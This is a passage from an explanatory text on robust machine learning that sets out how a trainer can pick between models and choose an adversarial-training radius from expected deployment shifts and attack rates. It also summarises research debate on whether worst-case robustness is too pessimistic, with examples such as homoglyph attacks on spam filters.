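One way to choose is to estimate what will happen in deployment and work out where the better model changes. In the first section's example, Model A had error rates of 2% in E1 and 40% in E3, and Model B had 8% and 12%. If only these two environments occur and E3 makes up a share $q$ of cases, the models are equally good when

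$$2(1-q)+40q=8(1-q)+12q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\tfrac{6}{34}\approx 17.6\%.$$

B is the better choice once E3 exceeds about 18% of cases, so a trainer only needs to judge whether E3 could grow that much, not forecast its share precisely. If the aim is the lowest expected error, the trainer can compare the average forecast with that threshold, because both error rates change linearly with $q$. For example, if E3 has a 10% chance of taking over completely and otherwise stays at 1%, its average share is 10.9%, which favours A. A trainer for whom a 40% error rate would be a disaster should still choose B.

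The same calculation works for attacks on single inputs. Suppose an attacker alters some share of the pictures by up to 8/255. Hou and Liu's CIFAR-10 figures imply the following choices.

| Share of pictures under attack | Training radius with the fewest errors |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | 0 |
| 9 to 19% | 1/255 |
| 19 to 25% | 2/255 |
| 25 to 40% | 4/255 |
| Above 40% | 8/255 |

If all errors do equal harm, a trainer should often use a smaller radius than the attacker's, even when the attacker's radius is known. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, adversarial training is worthwhile once about 1% of inputs are attacked, and training at the full radius is worthwhile once about 6% are.

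The trainer can also rule out changes that can't reach the model. Salman and colleagues sent altered messages through real phone networks to see which alterations survived. One alteration, which reverses the order of characters on the screen, had fooled many filters in the laboratory. It didn't arrive intact, so they excluded it from their threat model.

If data from several environments are available, the trainer can hold one back, train on the others at several radii, and keep the radius that does best on the held-back environment. The choice of radius can matter a lot. On objects in context, Xin and colleagues' per-environment method reached 72.6% with a radius between 0.01 and 0.1, but with a radius between 1 and 10 it reached at most 67.9%, which is worse than ERM. They chose the settings on one environment and ran the final test on another. This approach assumes that the real deployment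 will differ from the training data about as much as the held-back environment does.

Statistical calibration sets the radius by the sampling error, which for a Pearson ball around 10,000 examples gives about 0.0003 at 95% confidence. B becomes the better model when E3's share rises from 1% to 18%. That shift multiplies the weight of E3's examples by 18, so covering it takes a radius of about $0.01\times(18-1)^2\approx2.9$, roughly ten thousand times the calibrated one. The calibrated radius is a reasonable minimum, but it protects only against an unlucky sample from an environment that stays the same.

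### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that the attacks in this field are usually far too strong, and that the race between new attacks and new defences has been a dead end since about 2020. They would prefer work on certified defences or on realistic threats, meaning black-box attacks and shifts that no opponent has designed. They note that many researchers who used to study adversarial attacks have already moved on to natural shifts.

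Vandenburgh (2023) makes a philosophical version of the objection in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. People can know they are looking at a zebra even though a trickster could have painted a mule to look like one. That possibility undermines their knowledge only where such tricks are likely. Similarly, a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid can be trustworthy where SARS is very rare, but not in a hospital with many SARS patients. For Vandenburgh, robustness matters against the shifts and attacks one can expect in deployment, and keeping attackers away from the inputs may work as well as making the model robust.

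Relying on rarity is risky because an attacker can make a rare case common. If a model fails on one ordinary input in a million, its users may never notice. But if one user in a thousand knows how to trigger the failure and does so every time, the model fails a thousand times as often. Such knowledge also spreads. Vassilev points out in NIST's announcement that when hackers find a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another soon after.

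Training a model for natural shifts can leave it vulnerable to an attacker. Zou and Liu attacked models trained with ERM and with six methods designed for natural shifts. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on four of the five datasets and to 11% or less on the fifth. Two methods designed for both natural shifts and attacks brought average accuracy above 53%. An attacker doesn't need unrealistic powers to do damage. In Salman and colleagues' tests, replacing letters with look-alike characters (homoglyphs) cut the share of spam caught by Mezo, an Android messaging app, from 89.6% to 41.2%.

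Vandenburgh accepts that full adversarial robustness may be necessary where nobody can secure the inputs and attackers are likely to be sophisticated, as in detecting social media bots. Spam filters and public chatbots also fit this description. An X-ray model on a hospital's internal network mostly doesn't, and its trainer will probably gain more from collecting data at other hospitals than from using a larger norm ball. A system that faces both attackers and data unlike its training data needs a separate test for each, because improving one kind of robustness can weaken the other. Zou and Liu cite two studies in which adversarial training made models rely more on misleading features such as the background.
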